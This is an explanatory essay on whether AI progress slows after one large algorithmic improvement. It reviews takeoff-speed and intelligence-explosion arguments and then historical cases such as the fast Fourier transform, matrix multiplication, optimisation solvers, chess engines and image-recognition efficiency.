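# Whether AI progress slows after one large algorithmic improvement

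## The claim that progress slows after one large improvement

AI systems improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better ways to use the computing power they have. Most new methods are small refinements, but occasionally one changes what the whole field can do, as happened with the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Forecasters disagree about what follows such a large improvement. Some expect progress to slow because new ideas will be harder to find, leaving it to depend mainly on more chips. Others expect each improvement to make the next one easier.

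Whether progress slows after one large improvement affects takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Writers have measured this interval differently. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, which measured the time from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

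The slowdown claim combines three statements. First, the initial gain is large, and no gain of the same size follows soon. Second, each further unit of improvement takes more research effort than the last. Third, the remaining progress comes mainly from computing power, so its pace depends on the supply of chips. Any of these could be true without the others. Ideas could become steadily harder to find while another big one still turns up three years later. Computing power could drive most of the progress for a decade simply because it was cheap, even if good ideas were no scarcer than before.

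The opposing view is that gains compound, and it has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, improvements multiply. If one method halves the cost of training and another cuts it to a third, together they cut it to a sixth, provided they do not interfere. That gives steady growth for as long as good ideas keep arriving at the same rate. The strong form adds that each improvement brings the next one sooner, because better AI does more of the research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended the strong form at length in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of August 2026. He argued that machine-learning innovations usually stack, and that once AI matches the top human experts at AI research, the field might make four or five years' worth of progress in a single year.

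### Breakthroughs by people and speed-ups from AI

"First large improvement" can mean either a breakthrough that people find, such as the Transformer, or the first large speed-up from AI systems doing AI research. A slow period could follow either, though for different reasons.

After a breakthrough by human researchers, roughly the same research community continues with a new tool, and the pace of progress depends on how much the new method leaves to discover. That could be very little, or it could be a great deal because nobody has yet tuned the method or made the easy refinements. When AI speeds up research, the research workforce itself changes, and it will change again if the research produces better AI. Progress then slows if this feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, or if it is limited by something that more AI researchers cannot supply.

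Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe one way progress could slow after a large improvement, which they call a growth spurt. AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold cut in the computation that process uses reduces the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. A second tenfold cut reduces the total only to 50.5, a 1.09-fold gain, and no further work on that process can bring it below 50. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, code that runs at half the maximum possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

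Humans made most of the breakthroughs behind chess programs, mathematical solvers, image recognition, the Transformer, training data and reasoning models. These cases bear on AI doing AI research only indirectly, by showing how quickly a field runs short of ideas. The evidence on the speed-up from AI itself consists of formal models of automated research and the acceleration that evaluators measured inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

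### The early debate

The view that improvements compound came first. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He gave a reason to think that a machine could improve on itself, but did not estimate by how much or with what resources. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that the explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the self-improvement loop hits a bottleneck.

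The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the question in late 2008 and debated it again in 2011. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated it as a problem about returns on investment, asking how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Physicists describe such a pile by k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If research worked the same way with k = 0.5, an improvement of one unit would lead to a further half unit, then a quarter, and the total would never pass two. With k = 1.1, the successive gains would be 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, and they would keep growing. So when k is below one, a push from outside can still produce a sizeable gain before progress levels off. The Chicago physicists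 saw the neutron count rise and then level off each time they drew a control rod partway out, except the last time, when it kept rising.

Yudkowsky called the case where k is below one an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for it is that most search problems require exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, and that the easiest improvements run out quickly. An AI that invests work w in itself would get back log(w), and reinvesting that would give log(w + log(w)). For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908 and the second is 6.915, and later returns are almost the same.

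In the "combustion" scenario, k is slightly above one. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as clever people reinvested what they discovered, and AI would gradually raise that growth rate without breaking the pattern. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, adding that Hanson had not confirmed it. The "explosion" scenario requires k well above one. The main evidence for it is human evolution, in which large gains in thinking did not take exponentially longer periods of selection. People have also never been able to use the profits of science to speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could rewrite its own algorithms.

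None of these scenarios quite matches the slowdown claim. The fizzle is the closest because easy improvements run out, but it lacks the large first gain, since life in Yudkowsky's scenario continues mostly as before. In the combustion scenario, growth speeds up and stays fast.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, a later version of the number k, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and die away if it is below one. The paper also notes that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. A year of fast progress is therefore weak evidence about whether the next year will be faster.

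Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* for a "slow takeoff", by which he meant continuous acceleration, not a lull after a breakthrough. He argued that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that will already have transformed the world. His test was whether the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than any ordinary boom. Astral Codex Ten points out that a slow takeoff is in one sense the faster kind, because early AI systems are already speeding up research at a stage when, in the sudden-jump story, everyone is still waiting for the key insight.

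The part of the slowdown claim about computing power has a separate history. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalling that the field lacked ideas around 2011, and that he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. Then the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed that simply training a bigger model made it better at a wide range of practical tasks. Karpathy said better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity", but immediately added "possibly not forever". He was describing what limited progress at the time, and did not say that ideas had become harder to find or that progress would slow.

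Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has since suggested that the period Karpathy described is over. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. On that reading, a period in which computing power determines the rate of progress falls between breakthroughs and can end.

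### Who has made the slowdown claim

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, comes closest to making this claim in his own name. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that 2026 will feel like a huge step as AI takes over much of the engineering in AI development, but that in hindsight the trend will look more linear than exponential. He attributes this to several frictions. AI agents are good at optimising a single measure, but building a leading model requires balancing many. Thousands of similar agents tend to come up with the same solutions, and people still decide who gets the chips. Lambert also draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes further advances harder.

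Lambert describes a large gain and rising costs afterwards, but he is less definite about computing power. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. His account of recent history also fits poorly with a single large gain. He counts the scaling that led to GPT-4 in 2023, the reasoning models that had arrived by 2025, and the current automation of engineering, which makes three big steps in about three years.

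Davidson draws the most explicit link between scarcer ideas and computing power in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where he sets out the argument in order to examine it. In a dialogue, an imagined sceptic argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, that later ones take more experiments and more computing power, and that progress must therefore slow once the experiments are as efficient as they can be. The sceptic assumes a fixed stock of chips. Without that assumption, the argument implies that progress depends on chips, but not that it will be slow.

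Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, also made parts of this claim. He suggested that the easy improvements would be used up by 2030, and said he had long expected shortages of computing power and human expert data to hold AI back. But it would be misleading to count him as a believer now. He thought Greenblatt had made a good case that the speed-up was plausible, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes his prediction in November that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only "a couple of months away". Salvaggio is sceptical for a different reason, as he doubts that success on tasks with automatically checkable answers carries over to the rest of research.

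In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considered why an acceleration in AI progress might fade. Data, training compute or experiments could run short, or AI's research skills could be too narrow. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

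### Putting ideas and computers in the same unit

Researchers compare the benefit of a new method with that of a bigger computer by measuring both in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the old method's training compute divided by the new method's when both reach the same performance. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and the new method needs 10²⁴, the gain is 3.

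Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. Suppose a developer has been using 3 × 10²⁴ operations with the old method, then switches to the new one and uses four times as many, 12 × 10²⁴. The resulting model performs as well as one trained with the old method on 36 × 10²⁴ operations. Effective compute has risen twelvefold, by a factor of 3 from the new method and a factor of 4 from the additional operations. Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy uses the same multiplication and gives the example that one operation using 2025 software may be worth ten using 2020 software.

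Published estimates often give the gain per year. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. They also report a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in what it takes to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which averages out to a factor of about 2.5 a year. These averages cannot show whether progress slowed, because one very large gain followed by years of small ones can give the same total as a steady run of moderate gains. Most such estimates also count better training data along with better algorithms, so they measure software progress as a whole. The gain can also depend on model size, so a method that cuts compute threefold for a small model may cut it by more for a large one.

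### Diminishing returns without a slowdown

Research has diminishing returns when each further unit of effort yields a smaller proportional improvement than the one before. Diminishing returns do not imply that progress slows.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 researcher-years, the next 200 and the one after that 400. A fixed staff of 100 needs one year, then two, then four, so progress slows sharply. If the staff doubles every year, efficiency also doubles every year, although each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. If the staff triples every year, efficiency doubles roughly every eight months.

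Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI companies have been adding effort very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Ideas in AI could therefore have become much harder to find over that period without visibly slowing progress.

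The slowdown claim therefore holds only if ideas are scarce and research effort stops growing fast enough to compensate. Human research staff cannot triple every year for long, but AI systems doing research might sustain that growth, and Greenblatt's forecast depends on their doing so. In his forecast there is no time to build many more chips, so better methods would have to make up for the missing hardware. He estimates that five years of ordinary AI progress would therefore take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. Whether AI labour could do that much depends partly on how far it can substitute for the computing power that experiments use, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as an open question.

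When we examine a past case, we need to know more than whether the yield per researcher fell. We ask the same four questions about each case, from chess programs to Anthropic's research in 2026: how large the first gain was, what followed it, how much of what followed needed more computing power, and how good the evidence is.

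## Chess programs, solvers and classical algorithms

Computer scientists have been improving some algorithms for more than half a century, long enough to see what happened after the first big gain. The record is unusually clear because they can count the steps a method takes, as a function of the problem size n, without running it on a particular machine. Doubling n doubles the work for a method of order n and quadruples it for a method of order n².

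### The fast Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform computes the strength of each frequency in a signal, such as a sound recording, from n samples. The direct method uses every sample to compute every frequency, so it takes about n² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that reuses intermediate sums across frequencies and takes only about n log n operations, where log n is the number of times n must be halved to reach one.

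Ten halvings bring 1,000 down to about one, so for n = 1,000 the fast method takes roughly 10,000 operations instead of a million, a 100-fold reduction. For n = 1,000,000 it takes about 20 million instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold reduction. The algorithm's advantage is therefore 500 times greater on the larger problem, and some improvements to neural networks also help more at larger scale. In such cases it is hard to separate the algorithm's contribution from the hardware's, because people attempt the larger problem only once they have the machines for it.

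No comparable gain followed for six decades. Researchers only reduced the constant in front of n log n. The basic version of the method takes about 5n log n additions and multiplications. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) gives 3.75n log n, a quarter less, as the best count it cites for lengths that are powers of two.

AI systems reopened the problem in 2026. In September OpenAI released a method that reduces the factor log n to (log n)^(1−δ), where δ is a very small positive number. Other people then raised δ to about 0.00302, and in November Yao and Liu, working with OpenAI's Codex, raised it by another 5.9 billionths. They also calculated that the circuit they were using could not take δ past about 0.003020166, which is very close to the value they had reached. For a million samples, a δ of 0.003 saves less than 1% of the operations,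 even if the constant factor is no worse than before.

On 24 November OpenAI published a construction that brings δ arbitrarily close to one half, so that the count approaches n√(log n). Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains that the circuit shares work between outputs, predicts many values with few operations and then repairs the errors. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so this second jump reduces the count at most about 4.5-fold, before including any increase in the constant. The first jump reduced it 50,000-fold. OpenAI also proved that no circuit of this kind can do better than a constant times n√(log n), which leaves almost no room for a third jump.

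### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication has a less tidy history. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way of multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ operations. Researchers track progress by the exponent ω, the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen tried in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices requires eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks within larger n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.807 multiplications. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that, for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this means about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, or 3.8 times fewer.

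Over the next two decades, several ideas lowered the exponent to about 2.3755, which Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached in their 1990 paper. Then progress almost stopped. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024), in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, note that every improvement since 1986 had used the same technique, the laser method. Their own improvement lowered the bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286. By 2025 the record was 2.371339. In August 2026 Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reached 2.371177. They reformulated the optimisation problem at the core of the laser method so that they could solve a larger version of it, then refined their optimiser with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. In October *A faster matrix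 multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound by another 0.000018.

That same month OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it published a proof that the exponent cannot be lower, and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. The new proof rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September.

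The table converts these changes into savings for matrices with a million rows and columns, assuming that the constant factors stay the same.

| Period | Change in exponent | Saving at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 (Strassen) | 3 to 2.807 | 14-fold |
| 1969 to 1990 | 2.807 to 2.3755 | 390-fold |
| 1990 to October 2026 | 2.3755 to 2.3712 | 1.06-fold |
| October 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.3712 to 2.25 | 5.3-fold |

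Strassen's 1969 gain in matrix multiplication was not the largest, and progress did not slow until twenty years later. It then stayed slow for thirty-six years.

Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, distinguishes inventing new frameworks for bounding the exponent from finding good constructions within a framework. The long plateau consisted of the second kind of work, which by the end involved heavy numerical optimisation and brought gains in the fourth or fifth decimal place. According to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), OpenAI's model made progress by starting from identities for multiplying polynomials, whereas earlier work had built on an identity of Coppersmith and Winograd. Ideas had become very hard to find within the laser method, but that was weak evidence about how many remained outside it.

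Other researchers quickly reworked the new proof. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) extended it from the complex numbers to every number system of the relevant kind. *Polynomial Packings* gave an explicit algorithm, which the original proof lacked. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explained why the proof's ingredients could not lower the exponent further. The new framework therefore reached its limit almost at once, whereas researchers had refined the laser method for decades.

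Almost none of this has made computers faster. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) knew of no working implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, because the constant factors are enormous. The 9/4 result is also theoretical, and NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* says it will not speed up AI systems overnight. Gains for matrices of practical size have been much smaller. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices in 49 multiplications, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

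### A survey of 113 problems

Two famous problems are too few to establish a general pattern. Sherry and Thompson looked for one in 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each made up of exact algorithms for one problem, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the order of growth of the worst-case running time. By that standard, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

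Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The gains in this second group typically came from replacing a method whose running time grew exponentially with the problem size, n, with one whose running time grew as a power of n. No realistic amount of hardware could have matched these gains, because an exponential method can be impractical even at n = 100.

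The families between these extremes look better or worse depending on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson compared each family's average yearly gain with the improvement in computer chips:

| Problem size | Median family's gain per year | Families that outpaced hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% | 30% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 28% | 43% |

For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceed gains from hardware only when the problem size, n, reaches about a trillion. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total algorithmic gain is 15-fold at n = 100 and about four million-fold at n = 100 million.

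These yearly averages don't show when the improvements happened. Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as "large, but infrequent", whereas hardware improved smoothly. One of their examples is arranging items in a search tree to make the average lookup as fast as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to order n³, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n the same year. Half a century later, nobody had found an exact method with a lower order of growth.

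Progress also slowed across the whole collection. During the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already have been as good as mathematics allows, that the easy discoveries may have been made, or that researchers may have moved to methods that give approximate answers. Only the second reason is the mechanism in the slowdown claim. The first is a limit that no number of good researchers could overcome, and the third is a change in what researchers chose to work on.

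The survey's method also makes progress look more like a series of jumps. An algorithm that runs three times faster with the same order of growth does not count as an improvement, so years of steady tuning would appear as a flat line. Sherry and Thompson checked whether better orders of growth came with much larger constants, which could make the jumps illusory. In the 65% of families for which they could reconstruct full step counts, the constants made almost no difference, though matrix multiplication is an exception.

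### Solvers and chess engines

Programs that people use every day have improved more smoothly. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers chess and Go programs, physics simulation, factoring, machine learning, mixed-integer programming, and SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. Grace found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Most improvements were incremental, and progress was fairly smooth over the years. According to its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI collected the data to inform the debate about an intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky had set out the same year.

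Grace's results do not really contradict Sherry and Thompson's, because Grace measured the performance of working programs and Sherry and Thompson measured theoretical improvements in algorithms. A working program combines dozens of techniques, and its developers can improve any of them. A single theoretical advance may matter only for some inputs, or may enter the program years after its discovery. The combined effect of many such changes looks smooth even if each was a small jump.

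Optimisation solvers have the most detailed record. A linear program is a problem of finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, for example how much to produce at each of several factories. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, which makes it far harder to solve. Robert Bixby, who co-founded two of the main solver companies, reported in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) that algorithms for linear programs became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. The combined speedup was more than five million-fold. For mixed-integer programs, one commercial solver became about 29,000 times faster between its 1991 and 2007 versions on the same hardware.

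The largest step in that series, a roughly tenfold gain, came midway through, in the late 1990s. It resulted mostly from theory that mathematicians had published over the previous thirty years but nobody had built into a commercial solver. The other versions together contributed a factor of about 2,900, so the largest step accounts for only a small part of the total gain.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, while hardware became about 20 times faster. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress fell from about 66% in Bixby's earlier period to 12% for linear programs, and from about 90% to 23% for mixed-integer programs.

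This is probably the best support for the slowdown claim among these cases. But hardware progress also slowed, from about 59% a year to 17%. If faster machines let developers test more ideas, or make slow but clever techniques worth using, the slowdown in hardware may have caused part of the slowdown in algorithms. The figures cannot distinguish this from a shortage of ideas. They also come from different collections of test problems, and Koch and colleagues warn that theirs understate the progress. A speed ratio leaves out the many problems that modern solvers finish in seconds but old ones could not finish in any reasonable time.

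In chess, researchers can run a new program on an old machine. IBM needed a purpose-built supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2020 a LessWrong author writing as hippke estimated that the free chess engine Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop PC from 1994, searching only as many positions as that machine allowed. He estimated that the total algorithmic gain was equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress. A full comparison would also run the old engines on modern hardware, which they were not designed to exploit.

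Chess programs then made another large improvement. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network trained entirely on games against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the training games. Stockfish still relied on hand-written scoring rules. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that judges positions and runs on an ordinary processor, adapting a design that Yu Nasu had introduced for Japanese chess two years earlier. In their tests the new version gained about 90 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to score about 63% in a match against the old one. Later releases have kept adding smaller gains.

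This second jump came after decades of refinement and depended partly on computing power. Neural networks were an old idea, but training one to judge chess positions well took a very large number of example positions, which engines first had to generate and score. Most of the additional computing took place before the game began, so the user's computer did not have to be faster.

### How the choice of examples affects the answer

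For exact textbook problems, the most common outcome is little or no improvement after the first algorithm. Large gains usually came in one or two steps, followed by long periods without further progress. Solvers and chess engines normally improve steadily, with an occasional jump. Repeated jumps over many decades are less common, although matrix multiplication and chess had them, and the Fourier transform joined them in 2026.

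Famous examples can mislead in either direction. The fast Fourier transform suggests that almost no progress follows one great idea, whereas solvers suggest continued improvement. AI Impacts, summarising Grace's report, warns that mixed-integer programming attracted attention after the fact because it had improved so much. Progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent. The same bias affected a 2010 claim by President Obama's science advisers that, in many areas, better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson found that the data behind this claim came from linear solvers alone.

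The results from 2026 also have a selection problem. OpenAI published the problems its model solved, but there is no list of those on which it made no progress. The results show that a plateau of 36 or even 60 years doesn't necessarily mean a field has run out of ideas, but they are weaker evidence of how often an AI system could end such a plateau.

Training a language model is more like building a solver than computing a Fourier transform. It combines many separate techniques, developers judge it by how well it works in practice, and nobody has proved how little computation it could require. If this comparison holds, a long series of moderate gains is more likely than a single jump with no further gains. The solver record also suggests that the yearly rate of improvement can fall to a fraction of its earlier level when hardware growth slows.

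## Image recognition after AlexNet

Researchers measured progress in image recognition for about a decade after an early breakthrough in neural networks. From 2010, research teams competed each year to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large image database, into 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five best guesses was right. In 2010 and 2011 every team had an error of at least 25%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, that had an error of 16.4%, while every other team was still above 25%.

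AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on whether one measures progress by the error, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The earlier rate is little more than a guess, because only two contests had taken place before AlexNet.

AlexNet, the first large improvement, already depended on extra computing power. It was a convolutional network, a type Yann LeCun had used in 1989 to read handwritten digits. His network was small, and graphics processors (GPUs) made a much bigger one practical. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPUs at first sped up neural networks 5 to 15 times, and more than 35 times by 2012. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs in five to six days.

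AlexNet also changed how much computing power researchers were willing to use. Before 2012, according to CSET's *AI and Compute*, the compute used for breakthrough models doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as Moore's law. After AlexNet, it grew far faster.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They took open-source versions of more than a dozen published networks, retrained most of them, and counted the operations each needed to reach the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. They calculated this count by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

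Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over the same period. Five networks in turn set a new record for the least training compute. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of the records.

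| Network | Date | Total reduction since AlexNet | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21-fold | 1.9-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25-fold | 1.2-fold |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44-fold | 1.8-fold |

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed only 8 passes through the images, compared with AlexNet's 90. ShuffleNet needed 24 passes and used about a fifth of AlexNet's operations per image. EfficientNet needed 4 passes and used half of AlexNet's operations per image.

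Hernandez and Brown credit several techniques, mostly on indirect evidence. Sparse designs leave out many of the connections between parts of a network. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers passed between layers, and its inventors reported that an earlier Google network needed 14 times less training to reach the same accuracy with it. Residual connections let information skip past a layer. Choosing the right size of network also helped, as shrinking one popular design to suit the AlexNet target made it 2.1 times more efficient. Google used an automated search to find EfficientNet's basic design.

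The 44-fold figure is approximate. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping there would have made the measured gain 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much a network changes at each training step. They did this for the newer networks but not for AlexNet, and it often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Part of the gain in GoogLeNet's row may therefore come from the better training schedule.

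The figure also leaves out savings from less precise arithmetic and better GPU software, which would raise it, and the compute Google used to search for EfficientNet's design, which would lower it.

### Whether the gains tailed off

Efficiency doubled about every 13 months up to GoogLeNet, then every 23 months up to MobileNet, then every 13 months again up to EfficientNet. Researchers improved efficiency another fourfold within about two years of early 2017, when the record could reasonably have suggested that the easy gains were gone. With only five records, shifting a publication date by a few months changes these rates noticeably, but they show no lasting slowdown. Hernandez and Brown suggested that a doubling time of five years would clearly indicate a slowdown, and progress was always much faster than that.

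No single later step dominated either. On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet accounted for about 39% of the total gain and the other four networks for the rest. Each network also combined several techniques, so the individual improvements were smaller than the steps in the table. This pattern looks more like the history of optimisation solvers than that of the Fourier transform.

Accuracy improved quickly too. GoogLeNet cut the top-5 error to 10.1% in 2014, and ResNet-50, a Microsoft network built around residual connections, cut it to 6.7% at the end of 2015. Each removed at least a third of the remaining errors, as AlexNet had done. By this measure, two more gains of about the same size followed within four years of AlexNet, which counts against the first part of the slowdown claim. However, ResNet-50 used five times as many operations per image as AlexNet, so better design was not the only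 cause of the improvement. The top-5 error also had little room left to fall. The better of two people who tried the task had an error of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

Nobody can say whether the later gains were smaller than AlexNet's in compute-equivalent terms. That would require estimating how much compute the older methods needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which Hernandez and Brown did not attempt. They argued that the first system to achieve something new might represent a gain of 100-fold or more over scaling up earlier methods. If that holds for AlexNet, its gain was larger than the next seven years of measured gains combined. But this argument rests on analogy, and some older methods might never have reached AlexNet's accuracy at any scale.

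### What a fixed accuracy target leaves out

Hernandez and Brown's method measures how much compute researchers need to repeat an old result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of their work, describes research as moving in two stages. Researchers first use a great deal of compute to reach a new capability, then refine their methods to reach it with much less. The 44-fold gain comes entirely from the second stage.

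The best network design for an old accuracy target may be a poor one for a new target. ResNet-50 was one of the most influential networks of the decade, yet it never held the record for matching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute. It needed nearly twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet to do so. VGG-11, which was also capable of far higher accuracy than AlexNet, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. MobileNet and ShuffleNet did set efficiency records, but their designers wanted networks small enough to run on phones.

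The measured rate of progress can also depend on the target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a statistical model to estimate how fast compute requirements fell for different levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only a program's first guess. The compute needed for 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. For 80% it halved every 6.7 months, and for 88%, close to the best results at the time, it halved about every three weeks.

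An old method can reach an easy target with moderate extra compute, which makes the savings from better algorithms look small. It may need an astronomical amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes almost any new method look like a huge advance. This distortion is worst for targets near the limit of what is possible. Hernandez and Brown also used ResNet-50's accuracy as a target and found that the compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in about four years, a pace similar to the AlexNet result.

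While some researchers were matching AlexNet with less compute, others were using far more to set accuracy records. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs. In 2019 Google trained NoisyStudent, then the most accurate network on ImageNet, on about 1,000 of its own AI chips for six days. Thompson and colleagues compared the error rates of published networks with the number of operations each performed, and estimated that compute rises with roughly the ninth power of performance. At that rate, halving the error would take about 500 times as much compute, with a 95% interval from 128 to about 15,000 times.

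Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to capture improvements in algorithms, and found that three years of progress was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. They were unsure how to interpret this, since better algorithms might mainly help with results that others had already achieved, or finding them might itself require more compute.

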